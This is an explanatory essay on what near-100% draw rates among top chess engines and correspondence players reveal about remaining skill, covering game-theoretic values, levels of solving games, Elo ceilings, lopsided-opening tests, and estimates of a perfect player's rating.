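# What High Draw Rates Say About How Much Skill Is Left in Games

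## What do a draw, a rating and perfect play mean?

The draw rate of a game is the share of its games that end without a winner. In some games, such as tic-tac-toe, it rises as players improve. Beginners lose at tic-tac-toe, but a child who has learned the right moves never does, and two players who both know them always draw. Even a computer that stores every possible position can only draw against that child. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, counted 5,478 possible positions, few enough to store on a cheap pocket device.

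Chess at the highest level has started to look similar. The strongest players are now engines, programs that play a board game, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. When two of the best start from a balanced position, they nearly always draw. Chessqueen, posting in the computer-chess forum thread *Chess is a Draw*, says this is why the organisers of one leading engine championship pick openings that favour one side. Perhaps there is almost no skill left to gain in chess either, and the engines are where the child is in tic-tac-toe. Or there may be more skill to gain that the results no longer show. Playing better doesn't improve a player's result if the opponent still draws, so two engines might draw with each other for years while both still misjudged a great many positions.

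### Working out the value of a position

Tic-tac-toe, chess, checkers and Go have some things in common. Two players want opposite results, there are no dice, and neither side hides anything. In a finite game of this kind every position has a game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when neither side makes a mistake. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives the standard definition as a rule that runs backwards from the end of the game. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. Then, for a position p:

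V(p) = the actual result, if the game is over at p

V(p) = the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m, otherwise

Here p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved.

A nearly finished game of tic-tac-toe is small enough to do by hand. It is X's turn:

```
X | . | .
O | O | X
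X | O | .
```

Three squares are empty and the game can finish in six ways.

| X plays | O replies | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| top middle | top right | X fills the last square | draw |
| top middle | bottom right | X completes the top row | X wins |
| top right | top middle | O has the middle column | O wins |
| top right | bottom right | X completes the top row | X wins |
| bottom right | top middle | O has the middle column | O wins |
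| bottom right | top right | X fills the last square | draw |

We can work out the value of each move by starting from the results and going left. If X takes the top middle, O can choose between a draw and a loss and will take the draw, so the move is worth 0 to X. If X takes the top right, O can choose between a win and a loss and will take the win, so the move is worth −1. The bottom right is also worth −1, because O can choose between a win and a draw and will take the win. X's best value is therefore 0, so the position is a draw, and the top middle is the only move that keeps it one. Repeating this step for every earlier position shows that the empty board is also a draw.

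Computers do this on a large scale using a method called retrograde analysis. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) describes how the method handles games in which pieces can move back and forth forever. The program marks a position as a win once any move from it leads to a position already marked as a loss for the opponent, and as a loss once every move from it leads to a position marked as a win for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked, the unmarked positions are draws.

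Perfect play is play that never makes the game-theoretic value worse for the player. Two perfect players can play quite differently, since all nine first moves in tic-tac-toe keep the draw. A draw also doesn't prove that either player played perfectly. In the last line of the table, X makes a losing move, O misses the win, and the game ends in a draw. Much the same can happen between the best humans. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) describes how, in the ninth game of the 2026 world championship match, the champion Gukesh was close to losing, with both players short of time, before his challenger Sindarov blundered on move 32. They agreed a draw nine moves later.

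### What it takes to solve a game

Solving a game requires a proof, but people often call a game "solved" once a machine can beat everybody. After Arthur Samuel's checkers program defeated a self-proclaimed master in 1962, word spread that checkers was solved. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) distinguished that reputation from two more serious achievements: having the world's best player, which they had by then in their program Chinook, and having a proof. Today's chess and Go engines are much stronger than any human, but neither game has been solved.

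Allis distinguished three levels of solving a game, according to how much has been proved. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of the starting position is known, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. The standard example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has no draws, and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning method, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow the same method. So the first player must have a win, but the argument does not identify a winning move.

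Solving a game weakly also requires a strategy for each side that secures at least the game-theoretic value from the starting position. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) did this for Othello, the disc-flipping game, and found that perfect play ends in a draw, as expert players had predicted. The resulting program never loses. It looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then calculates to the end of the game.

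A strong solution gives the right play from every legal position, including those that only bad play could produce. Tic-tac-toe has one, and so do many chess endgames with few pieces.

Allis required that strategies at the weak and strong levels run on reasonable resources, by which he meant roughly a good current computer and several minutes a move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, because anyone can write a program to search every line to its end, even though the search would never finish. In *How to program a never-losing chess engine*, Romano (2026) describes an algorithm that finds a strategy for never losing, if one exists, but does not claim that it would do so quickly.

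A weak solution may not contain the winning reply to an opponent's error, as Heule and Rothkrantz note in *Solving games*. Allis gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where someone who has weakly solved the game must at least draw but need not win, even when the opponent makes a win possible. Takizawa's later paper proposes a level between weak and strong that covers every position that can arise as long as at least one side plays perfectly. A strong solution includes those winning replies but does not try to provoke errors. Gévay and Danner computed what they call an ultra-strong solution to do that.

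### Has anyone proved that chess is a draw?

A basic theorem about finite games guarantees that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. *Tactics versus strategies* (Hamkins, 2025) discusses the theorem for chess. It doesn't show which of these is true, so it doesn't prove that chess is a draw under perfect play, though enthusiasts sometimes cite it as a proof.

The belief that chess is a draw with perfect play rests on experience. A correspondence player rated 2518 writes in *Is chess a draw?* (2026) that nobody has proved it, but that grandmaster practice and engine analysis strongly suggest it, which seems a fair summary. The Hex argument does not apply to chess, because having to move can hurt a player (zugzwang), so nobody has ruled out even a forced win for Black, though hardly anyone expects one.

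In September 2026, the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote that chess would one day be "fully solved like checkers", and the website Chess.com replied that there are vastly more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. Gomez (2026), in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X*, noticed that Musk and Chess.com were counting different things. There are around 10^120 possible games of chess, but only about 4.6 × 10^44 legal positions. The number of positions is a better measure of how hard chess is to solve, because each position needs only one value, however many games lead to it. That number is still forbiddingly large, more than 10^16 times the roughly 10^28 positions in Othello.

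A weak solution can skip most positions, and Takizawa had to examine far fewer in Othello than earlier researchers had predicted. That is some reason not to call a proof for chess impossible. Experts had also correctly guessed Othello's value, which mildly supports the belief that chess is a draw, though similar games do not always share a value. Gévay and Danner found that Morabaraba, a close relative of nine men's morris, is a win for the first player from the usual starting position, while nine men's morris itself is a draw. The draw in chess remains a well-supported belief, and anyone arguing from it should describe it as one.

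### What a rating measures

Players compare their strength by Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game, with 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula predicts an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a player is rated 200 points above the opponent, then −D/400 is −0.5 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or roughly 0.76. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points. That could mean 52 wins and 48 draws, or 76 wins and 24 losses, because E is the same in both cases.

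To assign ratings, organisers run the calculation in reverse and look for numbers that fit past results. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore measures a player's results only relative to a pool of players linked by games, directly or through common opponents. The correspondence player's 2518 comes from a pool in which people have days for each move and can analyse at length, so it can't be read as equal to a 2518 earned in a tournament hall.

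A rating does not measure how much of the game a player understands, as tic-tac-toe shows. If a child who never loses is in a pool with a computer that stores all 5,478 positions, they draw every game and get the same rating, although the computer has the correct move for positions the child has never seen. If beginners then join the pool, the ratings spread out, with the beginners at the bottom. The child's and the computer's ratings may also separate if one of them beats beginners more often, even though neither has learned anything.

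### Three kinds of room to improve

"Skill headroom" means the room a player has left to improve, and the phrase is ambiguous until one says improve at what.

One meaning of "skill left" is room for better results against the best existing opponents, as measured by match scores and ratings within the top group. If the starting position is a draw and the opponent always holds it, not even a perfect player can average more than half a point a game. The rules and the opponent's ability to hold the draw set this limit, whatever the challenger's ability.

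Headroom in accuracy is how often a player's moves make a position's value worse, counted over positions whose value is known. This count doesn't depend on the opponent. In the small example above, X makes an error by playing in the bottom right corner, whether or not O then misses the win. Nobody knows the value of most chess positions, so the count is exact only for positions that have been solved.

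A player that makes no errors can still get better at beating fallible opponents, meaning those who sometimes make moves that worsen the game-theoretic value for themselves. Gévay and Danner describe a nine men's morris program that plays from a strong solution and never makes such a move, yet draws many of its games even against novices. The program does not distinguish between draws, and it tends to reach positions where a single mistake would lose it the game, while its human opponent can make small mistakes without losing. A player that steered towards draws that are difficult for the opponent would win more of those games, also without making errors.

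The room to improve results can also disappear while errors remain. Suppose two engines play well enough to hold the draw in every position that comes up in their games with each other, but would misplay many positions that those games never reach. They will draw every game they play against each other. A third player who could steer games into those other positions, or a test that started from them, would expose the mistakes.

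## Does a draw rate near 100 percent show that both players are perfect?

In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* (November 2025), Uski reported two matches between Stockfish 17.1 and a newer development version. The games began from the normal starting position, without an opening book (a stored list of first moves). With 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds a move, 98 of 100 games were drawn. With double the time, all 100 were drawn, and no two games were the same. Uski told the computer-chess forum TalkChess that it was over and chess was solved.

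The replies were mostly about the word "solved". Jef Kaan accepted that a run of engine draws doesn't strictly settle the value of the starting position, but he thought the draws, together with years of rising engine ratings, amount to an ultra-weak solution, because Allis's definition requires only that the value has been "determined". Peter Berger had seen nothing close to a serious attempt at a solution. Berger has the better case, since chess has nothing like the proof for Hex. But both were arguing about the starting position, while the claim in Uski's title is about the players. A draw can also follow from a mistake on each side, as in the tic-tac-toe example.

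Human players have produced long runs of draws too. Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games of their 2018 world championship match, though both were far weaker than the engines of the day. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026), which cites this match, puts the draw rate at around 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among top engines. It attributes part of the human rate to caution, since professionals often care more about not losing than about winning.

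Weak play can also produce draws. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) describes self-play by Stockfish with its strength limited to three different levels, with about 600 games at each. The draw rate was 18.8% at a nominal rating of 1320, 12.7% at 2000 and 24.2% at 2500. Of the 113 draws at the lowest level, 46 ended with too little material left for checkmate and 35 reached a limit of 150 moves a side. Presumably one side had a winning position in many of those games but failed to win. An earlier run at the lowest level had given only 1.1% draws, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the set-up, but the draw rate doesn't have to rise with skill.

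### How much a run of draws proves

Suppose a fraction p of games between two engines would be decisive in the long run. The chance of seeing 100 draws in a row is (1 − p)^100. If p is 1%, that chance is about 37%. If p is 3%, it is almost 5%, so by the usual statistical standard, a match like Uski's can rule out only rates of about one decisive game in 33 or higher.

The two matches also don't show that doubling the time eliminated decisive games. Only two of the 200 games were decisive, and both would fall in the first match by chance about one time in four. The Stockfish team's FAQ recommends tens of thousands of games for measuring differences between engines this strong.

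Uski also passed on a much larger figure he had read elsewhere: an engine on a 64-core computer had played 75,000 games on the PlayChess server and lost two. Kaan guessed that both losses were accidents, such as a crash or a loss on time. If the figure is right, it is good evidence that a top engine on strong hardware almost never loses. It is weaker evidence of perfection, because a perfect player also never lets a win slip, and we can't tell from the number of losses how often the engine did.

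### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have weeks for a move and may consult engines, so their games are the closest we have to a test of what engines can do with plenty of time. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) started its 33rd world championship final in November 2022 with 17 players. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, it ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, and all ten wins came from games left unfinished when the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died suddenly. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The next final started in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, and Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, noted with regret that all of them were draws.

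In *Correspondence Chess*, Nickel (2015) put the share of draws in top tournaments at 80–90%. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put the share at around 98% for many tournaments.

These games are not independent tests of chess knowledge. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) includes a joke that 17 copies of Stockfish were playing. Another contributor, Uri Blass, doubted that every move was Stockfish's first choice but believed all the players checked their moves with it. Some of the draws also involved little play. Two of the eventual champions, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, drew in 15 moves after one began moving a bishop back and forth and the other did the same with a queen.

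A correspondence player who stops checking moves with an engine can quickly lose a drawn position. In *Is chess a draw?*, the correspondence player rated 2518 describes a current game that stayed even for 12 moves. The player then trusted instinct over the engine and pushed the wrong pawn, and the engine's evaluation fell by 2.9 pawns. Correspondence games at this level stay even mainly because the players check nearly every move with an engine.

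### How draws limit a rating gap

Draws also make strong players look closer together than they are. Let d be the share of games that end in draws, and suppose that the stronger player wins every one of the rest. The stronger player's expected score is then

E = d/2 + (1 − d) = 1 − d/2

Under the Elo formula, an expected score of E corresponds to a rating difference of D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). At draw rate d, a player's expected score is at most 1 − d/2, so the largest possible rating gap is 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d).

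| Draw rate | Best possible score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 35 Elo |
| 98% | 51% | 7 Elo |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3.5 Elo |

When 99% of games end in draws, a player who never loses can come out at most 3.5 Elo points above an opponent who never wins. The Stockfish FAQ gives a less extreme example of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. That is a convincing victory, but it amounts to a gap of only 60 Elo. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a gap of about 390.

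The ICCF ran into this problem with its own ratings. It asked the statistician Mark Glickman for a replacement, and adopted it in 2023. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, looked at 149,731 game results between players 50 points apart and found that draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, with a slight levelling off at the top. Where Elo always counts a draw as half a point, Glickman's model gives draws their own probability, which can depend on strength. Leaving out the advantage of the white pieces, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for player i against player j are in the proportions

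e^(θᵢ) : e^(θⱼ) : e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(θᵢ + θⱼ)/2)

where θ is a player's strength, β₀ sets how common draws are in general, and β₁ sets how fast they increase with strength. If β₁ is positive, a draw between two equal players is mild evidence that both are strong, and both ratings go up a little. The push is proportional to the chance that the game would have had a winner, so it fades as draws become certain. The new formula makes better use of the draws, but no formula can rank players who all draw with each other.

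Correspondence organisers are therefore trying to change the results that games produce. A tournament that began in November 2025 uses a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar as a tiebreaker. In the version that Rutar and other readers discuss below Nickel's article, a win scores 5–0, a level draw 2–2, and a draw in which one side ends with more material 3–1. One reader objected that the side with more material sometimes has the worse position, and that players would stop making sacrifices. The ICCF has also started a tournament in which players must begin from openings that favour one side. In *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), participant Harvey Williamson looked forward to an event where 99% of the games would not be draws.

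### Starting closer to a loss

Engine testers have used openings of that kind for years. The best-known event is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ends each season with a 100-game match called the superfinal. One expert, Jeroen Noomen, chose the openings for the Season 27 superfinal, and the engines had almost no freedom to vary them (*Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025). The games come in pairs, so each engine plays both sides of every opening.

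The results are very different from Uski's. In season 28, in 2025, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). In the season 29 superfinal, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newer engine called Reckless 59–41, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws, according to Chessdom. Chessdom's table of earlier superfinals lists 81 draws in a 2019 match and 50 in a 2023 match. Engines got much better over those years, which should have meant more draws from level openings, so the fall must come mostly from organisers choosing more lopsided openings.

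Most of the losses in these matches are weak evidence of which engine is better. In games 97 and 98 of season 28, the engines played a line of the French Defence and White won both times, so each engine won once. Leela won 21 games but only five pairs. The pairs are a fairer measure, though 50 of them is still a small sample. Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in an earlier stage of season 29. Blass replied that this stage had too few games to be meaningful, and that Leela had scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in the previous six superfinals.

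Stockfish releases show the same thing with more closely related players. The Stockfish team announced that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo over version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. By the formula above, a gap of 44 is impossible if more than about 87% of games end in draws. So the test behind that figure must have had a draw rate far below Uski's, and lopsided openings are the usual way to lower it.

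### A model of the draw margin

A simple model shows how two engines can be almost impossible to tell apart when they start from one opening and easy to tell apart when they start from another. Its numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Suppose each engine gives away a little ground during a game, measured in pawns. Let X be the amount the weaker engine gives away minus the amount the stronger one gives away. Across games, X is normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 pawn and a standard deviation of 0.3. A side loses if it ends up behind by more than the draw margin, which is 1 pawn, and otherwise the game is a draw.

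From a level start, the stronger engine wins only if X is above 1, which is three standard deviations above the mean and happens in about 0.135% of games. It loses if X is below −1, which happens in about 0.012%. The other 99.85% are draws, so only about one game in 680 has a winner. The stronger engine's expected score is 0.5006, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 Elo.

Now the same two engines play two games from an opening in which one side is already 0.9 pawn ahead, each taking the better side once. With the better side, the stronger engine wins if X is above 0.1, which happens half the time, and otherwise draws, so it scores 0.75 on average. With the worse side, it loses if X is below −0.1, which happens about 25% of the time, and it scores about 0.374 on average. Its average over both games is 0.562, a gap of about 43 Elo, even though neither engine has changed.

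| Size of the opening advantage | Draw rate | Gap between the same two engines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.85% | 0.4 Elo |
| 0.5 pawn | 94% | 12 Elo |
| 0.9 pawn | 62% | 43 Elo |
| 1.5 pawns | 6% | 12 Elo |

The last row shows that an opening can also be too lopsided. With a lead of 1.5 pawns, whichever engine has the better side nearly always wins, so the pair of games finishes 1–1. Pohl, who publishes sets of unbalanced openings for engine testing, advises switching to a set with a smaller advantage if the draw rate falls below 45%, because too many 1–1 pairs bring the engines' ratings closer together again.

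In the model, the stronger engine wins 37% of the pairs from the 0.9-pawn opening and loses 13%, a ratio of about three to one. That ratio and the 43 Elo difference are both close to the figures for Stockfish 19 against 18. The model has two adjustable numbers and can easily be made to fit two results, so this agreement shows only that its values are in a realistic range.

The one-pawn margin also has some basis. In recent versions of Stockfish, an evaluation of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and an evaluation of 0 means a draw is nearly certain. The Stockfish team fitted that scale to games Stockfish played against itself at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, the same speed as Uski's first match. But the scale now defines a pawn by winning chances, so the margin is partly a matter of definition.

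Real errors also don't follow a normal distribution exactly. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Uski (2025) posted the results of 50,000 very fast games between two copies of Stockfish, with 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 a move. The name of the opening set indicates advantages of about 0.9 to 1.2 pawns. Draws made up 45% of the games, about what the model predicts for equal players. But in 273 of the 25,000 pairs, one copy won both games, so it must have won once from the worse side. In the model, winning from the worse side takes a swing of at least 1.9 pawns, which is more than six standard deviations and should practically never happen. Either large errors are much more common than the model implies, or the evaluations of some openings were wrong. Rare large errors would also help explain why Uski's one-minute match had two decisive games in 100, when the model predicts one in several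 hundred.

### No errors, small errors or shared errors

A match in which every game is a draw has at least three possible explanations. The engines may make no errors. They may make errors too small to cross the draw margin. Or they may make errors large enough to lose, which neither engine detects because both misevaluate the same positions.

A player can give up ground and still be playing perfectly as long as the position remains a draw, because its game-theoretic value hasn't changed. Two engines could draw 100 games this way and still differ visibly in how much room they leave themselves before a loss. H. G. Muller, an engine programmer, made much the same point in *Perfect play*, in reply to Patrik Karlsson. Karlsson had proposed extending the curve of draw rates against ratings up to 100% to find the rating of a perfect player. Muller answered that 100% draws would mean only that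 the difference between two players' imperfections is too small to push closely matched opponents out of the draw zone.

Game pairs show that top engines make errors in the strict sense. Suppose one engine wins the first game of a pair and draws the second. Both games start from the same position, which has a single game-theoretic value. If that value is a draw, the loser of the first game must have made a losing move. If the position is a win for one side, whoever played that side in the drawn game must have made a move that gave up the win. Either way, the pair contains a value-changing error, and we can be sure of this without knowing the opening's true value. The same holds when one engine wins both games. A 1–1 pair may or may not contain errors.

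In the 50,000 fast games that Uski posted, 10,651 of the 25,000 pairs had a winner, so at least 43% of the pairs contain an error. The TCEC engines had far more time. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* puts the median game at over four hours. In season 28, Leela won five pairs, and Stockfish's final lead of 15 games implies that it won 19. At least 24 of the 50 pairs therefore contain an error, unless a game was wrongly scored as a draw under the rule that stops play once both engines evaluate the position as level.

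So the best engines are not perfect in every position. They may still be flawless from the normal start, since a perfect player might never enter these openings. The superfinals don't exclude that, but it is a smaller claim than Uski's. The two programs he tested were version 17.1 and a development version on the way to version 18. The Stockfish team later announced that version 18 gains up to 46 Elo over version 17 and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses. Much of that improvement probably separated the two programs that Uski could not tell apart.

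Shared errors are harder to measure, but some of the evidence for them is direct. In *human champion of computer chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd correspondence world championship, describes how an engine can rate a winning piece sacrifice as unsound even after days of analysis. When a player restarts the analysis from a position later in the line, the engine rates the sacrifice as winning. If two engines both make this mistake, neither will play the sacrifice or prevent it, and the game may end in a draw that one side could have won.

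The two engines in Uski's match shared most of their code, so they probably share many of these misjudgements. Engines with different designs are not fully independent either. The Stockfish team trained version 18's neural networks, which evaluate positions, on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For version 19, a strong Leela network scored all the training positions. If Leela misjudges a kind of position, Stockfish may well learn to do the same.

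One known weakness of engines is the fortress, a defensive set-up that the other side cannot break even with extra material. Kornrade, a contributor to Karlsson's thread, thought engines of the time could not grasp fortresses at all and would therefore never play perfectly. Another contributor, Kai Laskos, saw nothing special about such positions and expected engines of the same type to help solve chess in a few decades. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, the engine evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions did. This partly supports both views, since the earlier versions made mistakes in fortresses and ordinary development reduced them.

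The best-supported explanation for most of the draws is that the engines make small mistakes, but the margin for a draw is wide enough that these mistakes don't lose the game. This explains why nearly all games from level openings are drawn, and why gaps appear when the same engines start near the edge of that margin. Engines certainly share some errors, but the FAQ also describes draw rates close to 100% between different engines of similar strength, and shared errors alone could produce those rates only if there were a great many of them.

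### Tests that would separate the explanations

Starting games closer to the edge of the draw margin has already shown that engines make some errors. It reveals little about errors the engines share, because two engines with the same blind spot will still have it when they start from a lopsided opening.

A contributor to *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* suggests letting top engines choose their own opening moves against a range of weaker engines, perhaps around the strength of Rybka, a leading program of the late 2000s. The results would probably separate the top engines again, but they would measure how well each one beats fallible opponents. Weaker engines are unlikely to punish subtle errors that the top engines share.

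Endgame tablebases give the true value of every position with few pieces, so they allow an exact check of play in those endings. The 50,000-game test was partly an attempt at such a check. One copy of Stockfish could consult tablebases for up to six pieces, and the other could not. The copy with tablebases scored 1.3 Elo higher, with a margin of error of about 1.5. At that speed, mistakes in such endings must rarely lose half a point, though the result doesn't show how often middlegame mistakes do.

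For the middlegame, the most informative test would be to review the drawn games. A reviewer would follow the moves that both engines rejected, restarting the analysis several moves later as Edwards does, and count the positions where one side missed a win. There should be almost none if the engines' mistakes only slightly worsened their positions, but many if the engines share errors, with more found by each new generation of engines. The reviewing engine would need a different training history from the players, which is difficult to arrange when Stockfish learns from Leela.

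## How far above today's engines could a perfect player be rated?

The best engines still lose games they could have drawn, at least from lopsided openings, so a player who never made such mistakes would score better than they do. Some estimates put a perfect player's Elo rating at about 3200, below the ratings engines already have, while others put it above 5000.

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts that no human or machine will ever pass a rating of 4000. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, thinks that chess is a draw with perfect play and that an engine that calculates deeply enough can always secure that draw. Nobody could beat such an engine, however much computing power they had.

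That part of the argument is sound, because nobody can average more than half a point a game against a player who always holds the draw, so nobody can earn a higher rating than that player from those games. But the number 4000 doesn't follow from the argument. It is Friedel's own estimate of the level at which an engine could always hold the draw. The article describes a graph that levels off at 4000, but Friedel had asked ChatGPT to draw it that way.

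A perfect player's rating would be finite even if chess is not a draw. *God's Chess Rating* (Rutman, 2021) points out that any score below 100% against a given opponent corresponds to a finite rating gap. Someone who picks moves at random will, on very rare occasions, play a perfect game, so even a perfect player would score slightly below 100% against them.

A figure such as 4000 also depends on the rating list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted lists from a group of volunteers who test engines. Sixteen engines are rated above 4000 at Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on that list and 3829 on the list for Chess324, another shuffled variant. The engine Dragon 3.3 is rated 3998 and 3734. Stockfish leads Dragon by 95 points on both lists, but both engines are rated 264 points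 lower at Chess324. Friedel was talking about ordinary chess, so these ratings don't refute him. But a ceiling is meaningful only as a distance above a particular player on the same list.

### From a minimum score to a maximum rating

We can put a limit on that distance without finding a player who always holds the draw. Suppose a player averages at least p points a game against every possible opponent. No opponent can then average more than 1 − p against that player. By the Elo formula, an opponent's lead can therefore be at most

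D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − p)/p)

| Minimum score p | What it means for a player who never wins | Largest possible lead over that player |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | draws every game | 0 |
| 25% | draws one game in two | 191 |
| 10% | draws one game in five | 382 |
| 1% | draws one game in fifty | 798 |

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who investigates cheating in chess, has used this reasoning for years. Regan remarked in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012) that if a 2800 player such as Vladimir Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against some opponent, that opponent's rating could never exceed 3600. One draw in fifty is a score of 1%, which puts the opponent at most 798 points ahead, at 3598.

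Earlier the same year, Regan (2012), in *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream*, gave a ceiling of 3500 if Viswanathan Anand, then rated 2791, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player. That is also a 1% score, for which the formula above gives 3589. The lower figure fits a version of the Elo system based on the normal distribution, in which a 1% score corresponds to a gap of about 658 points. Both versions predict a 76% score for a player who is 200 points ahead, so ordinary games hardly distinguish them, but their gaps for a 1% score differ by 140 points. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* calls the underlying model restrictive because it gives all players the same spread of performance and leaves out draws. The model still works reasonably well for ordinary predictions, but a 1% score is far outside that range.

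Regan's more recent version, in *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), starts from an engine. He calls a strategy "top-class" if it can expect at least 0.25 points a game against every opposing strategy. He finds it plausible that the best engines are already top-class on ordinary hardware, with two hours a side plus 30 seconds a move, as long as they vary their moves a little at random. Without this, an opponent who knew exactly how the engine worked could find a position it would misplay and steer for it every time. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, nobody can be more than 191 rating points above it. Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that no player can be rated above the 3800s.

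The calculation is simple, but its result is only as reliable as the minimum score p that goes into it, and nobody has measured p. A match measures a score against one opponent, whereas p is a minimum over every possible opponent, including those nobody has built. In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan (2017) called his minimum a postulate. He supposed that a slightly randomised Stockfish 8 could score 10–15% against any strategy, which put the ceiling between 3500 and 3600. He said that a program scoring over 90% against Stockfish would refute the postulate.

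No program had come close. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had just beaten Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, but Stockfish still scored 36%, even with settings that critics thought had weakened it. Similarly, Leela has scored at least 41.5% against Stockfish in recent superfinals. These results are good reasons to expect a high minimum score against the kinds of opponents we know. But AlphaZero and Leela learned to play well in general, and an opponent designed to exploit one particular engine might do much better.

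In the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, Peter Gerdes objected that a perfect player with unlimited computing power could simulate the engine and push it towards positions where it was likely to go wrong. He thought 3600 might be a good estimate of the limit for engines people could build, with a sudden jump for a player with unlimited resources. Regan replied that he would randomise Stockfish's moves to guard against this kind of exploitation. Randomising stops an opponent from repeating one prepared win, but it doesn't help much if the engine misplays many similar positions in much the same way.

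Gerdes also considered that White might have a forced win but must find the only winning move every time. Stockfish would then have to play entire games perfectly to get its share of the points. Gerdes thought this unlikely because engines so often disagree about the best move. The objection is weaker if chess is a draw, because many moves may then be good enough.

Converting a score into a rating gap can also give the wrong answer. Ratings come from results against a whole pool of players, and the Elo formula may not fit every pair in it. A perfect player might score 75% against Stockfish, which implies a gap of 191 points, but do far better than Stockfish does against everyone else. Its rating could then be more than 191 points above Stockfish's.

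### Reading off the rating at zero error

Regan has another method, which uses moves instead of results. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain perhaps 1,500 important decisions. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) sets out the basic idea, which is to have a strong engine evaluate the alternatives in each position and then measure how much worse the player's moves are than the engine's preferred ones. Doing this for many players with known ratings shows which rating goes with which amount of error.

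In his 2012 paper, Regan used the engine Rybka 3, searching to a reported depth of 13 plies (a ply is one move by one side). He scaled down errors made when one side was well ahead, because a given difference in value affects people's choices less in such positions. For each rating level he then fitted a model with two parameters. One describes how sensitive players are to small differences in value, and the other how consistently they avoid poor moves. He used the fitted model to predict the average error on a fixed set of positions from world championship events. This predicted error, AEe, fell from 0.0883 pawns at a rating of 2200 to 0.0572 at 2700. A straight line through the results gave

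IPR = 3571 − 15413 × AEe

where IPR stands for Intrinsic Performance Rating. A player with an average error of 0.06 pawns gets a rating of about 2646, and a player with no error at all gets 3571.

This line is fitted to six levels that span only 500 rating points, and it extends another 871 points before reaching zero error, so small bends in the data can change the estimate a lot. A line through only the top four levels in Regan's table reaches zero error at about 3650, while a line through the bottom four reaches it at about 3500.

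More data did not settle how high a perfect player would be rated. *When Data Serves Turkey* (Regan, 2016) analysed 2.9 million positions from 48,416 games with two newer engines, Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7. The relationship between average error and rating was almost perfectly linear, with R² above 0.99. But each engine's line put perfect play at no more than 3200, below the engines' own published ratings of 3337 and 3354.

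Those errors were unscaled. Players rated around 2600 made errors averaging 0.12 pawns when they were 0.75 pawns ahead, twice the average in level positions. When Regan scaled the errors to remove this effect, the fit improved slightly and the rating of perfect play rose to nearly 3400. He pointed out that the unscaled version already fitted extremely well, so he could have stopped there and announced that a very large data set put perfect play at 3200. A close fit to the players in the data therefore doesn't establish the rating of perfect play, which is far above theirs.

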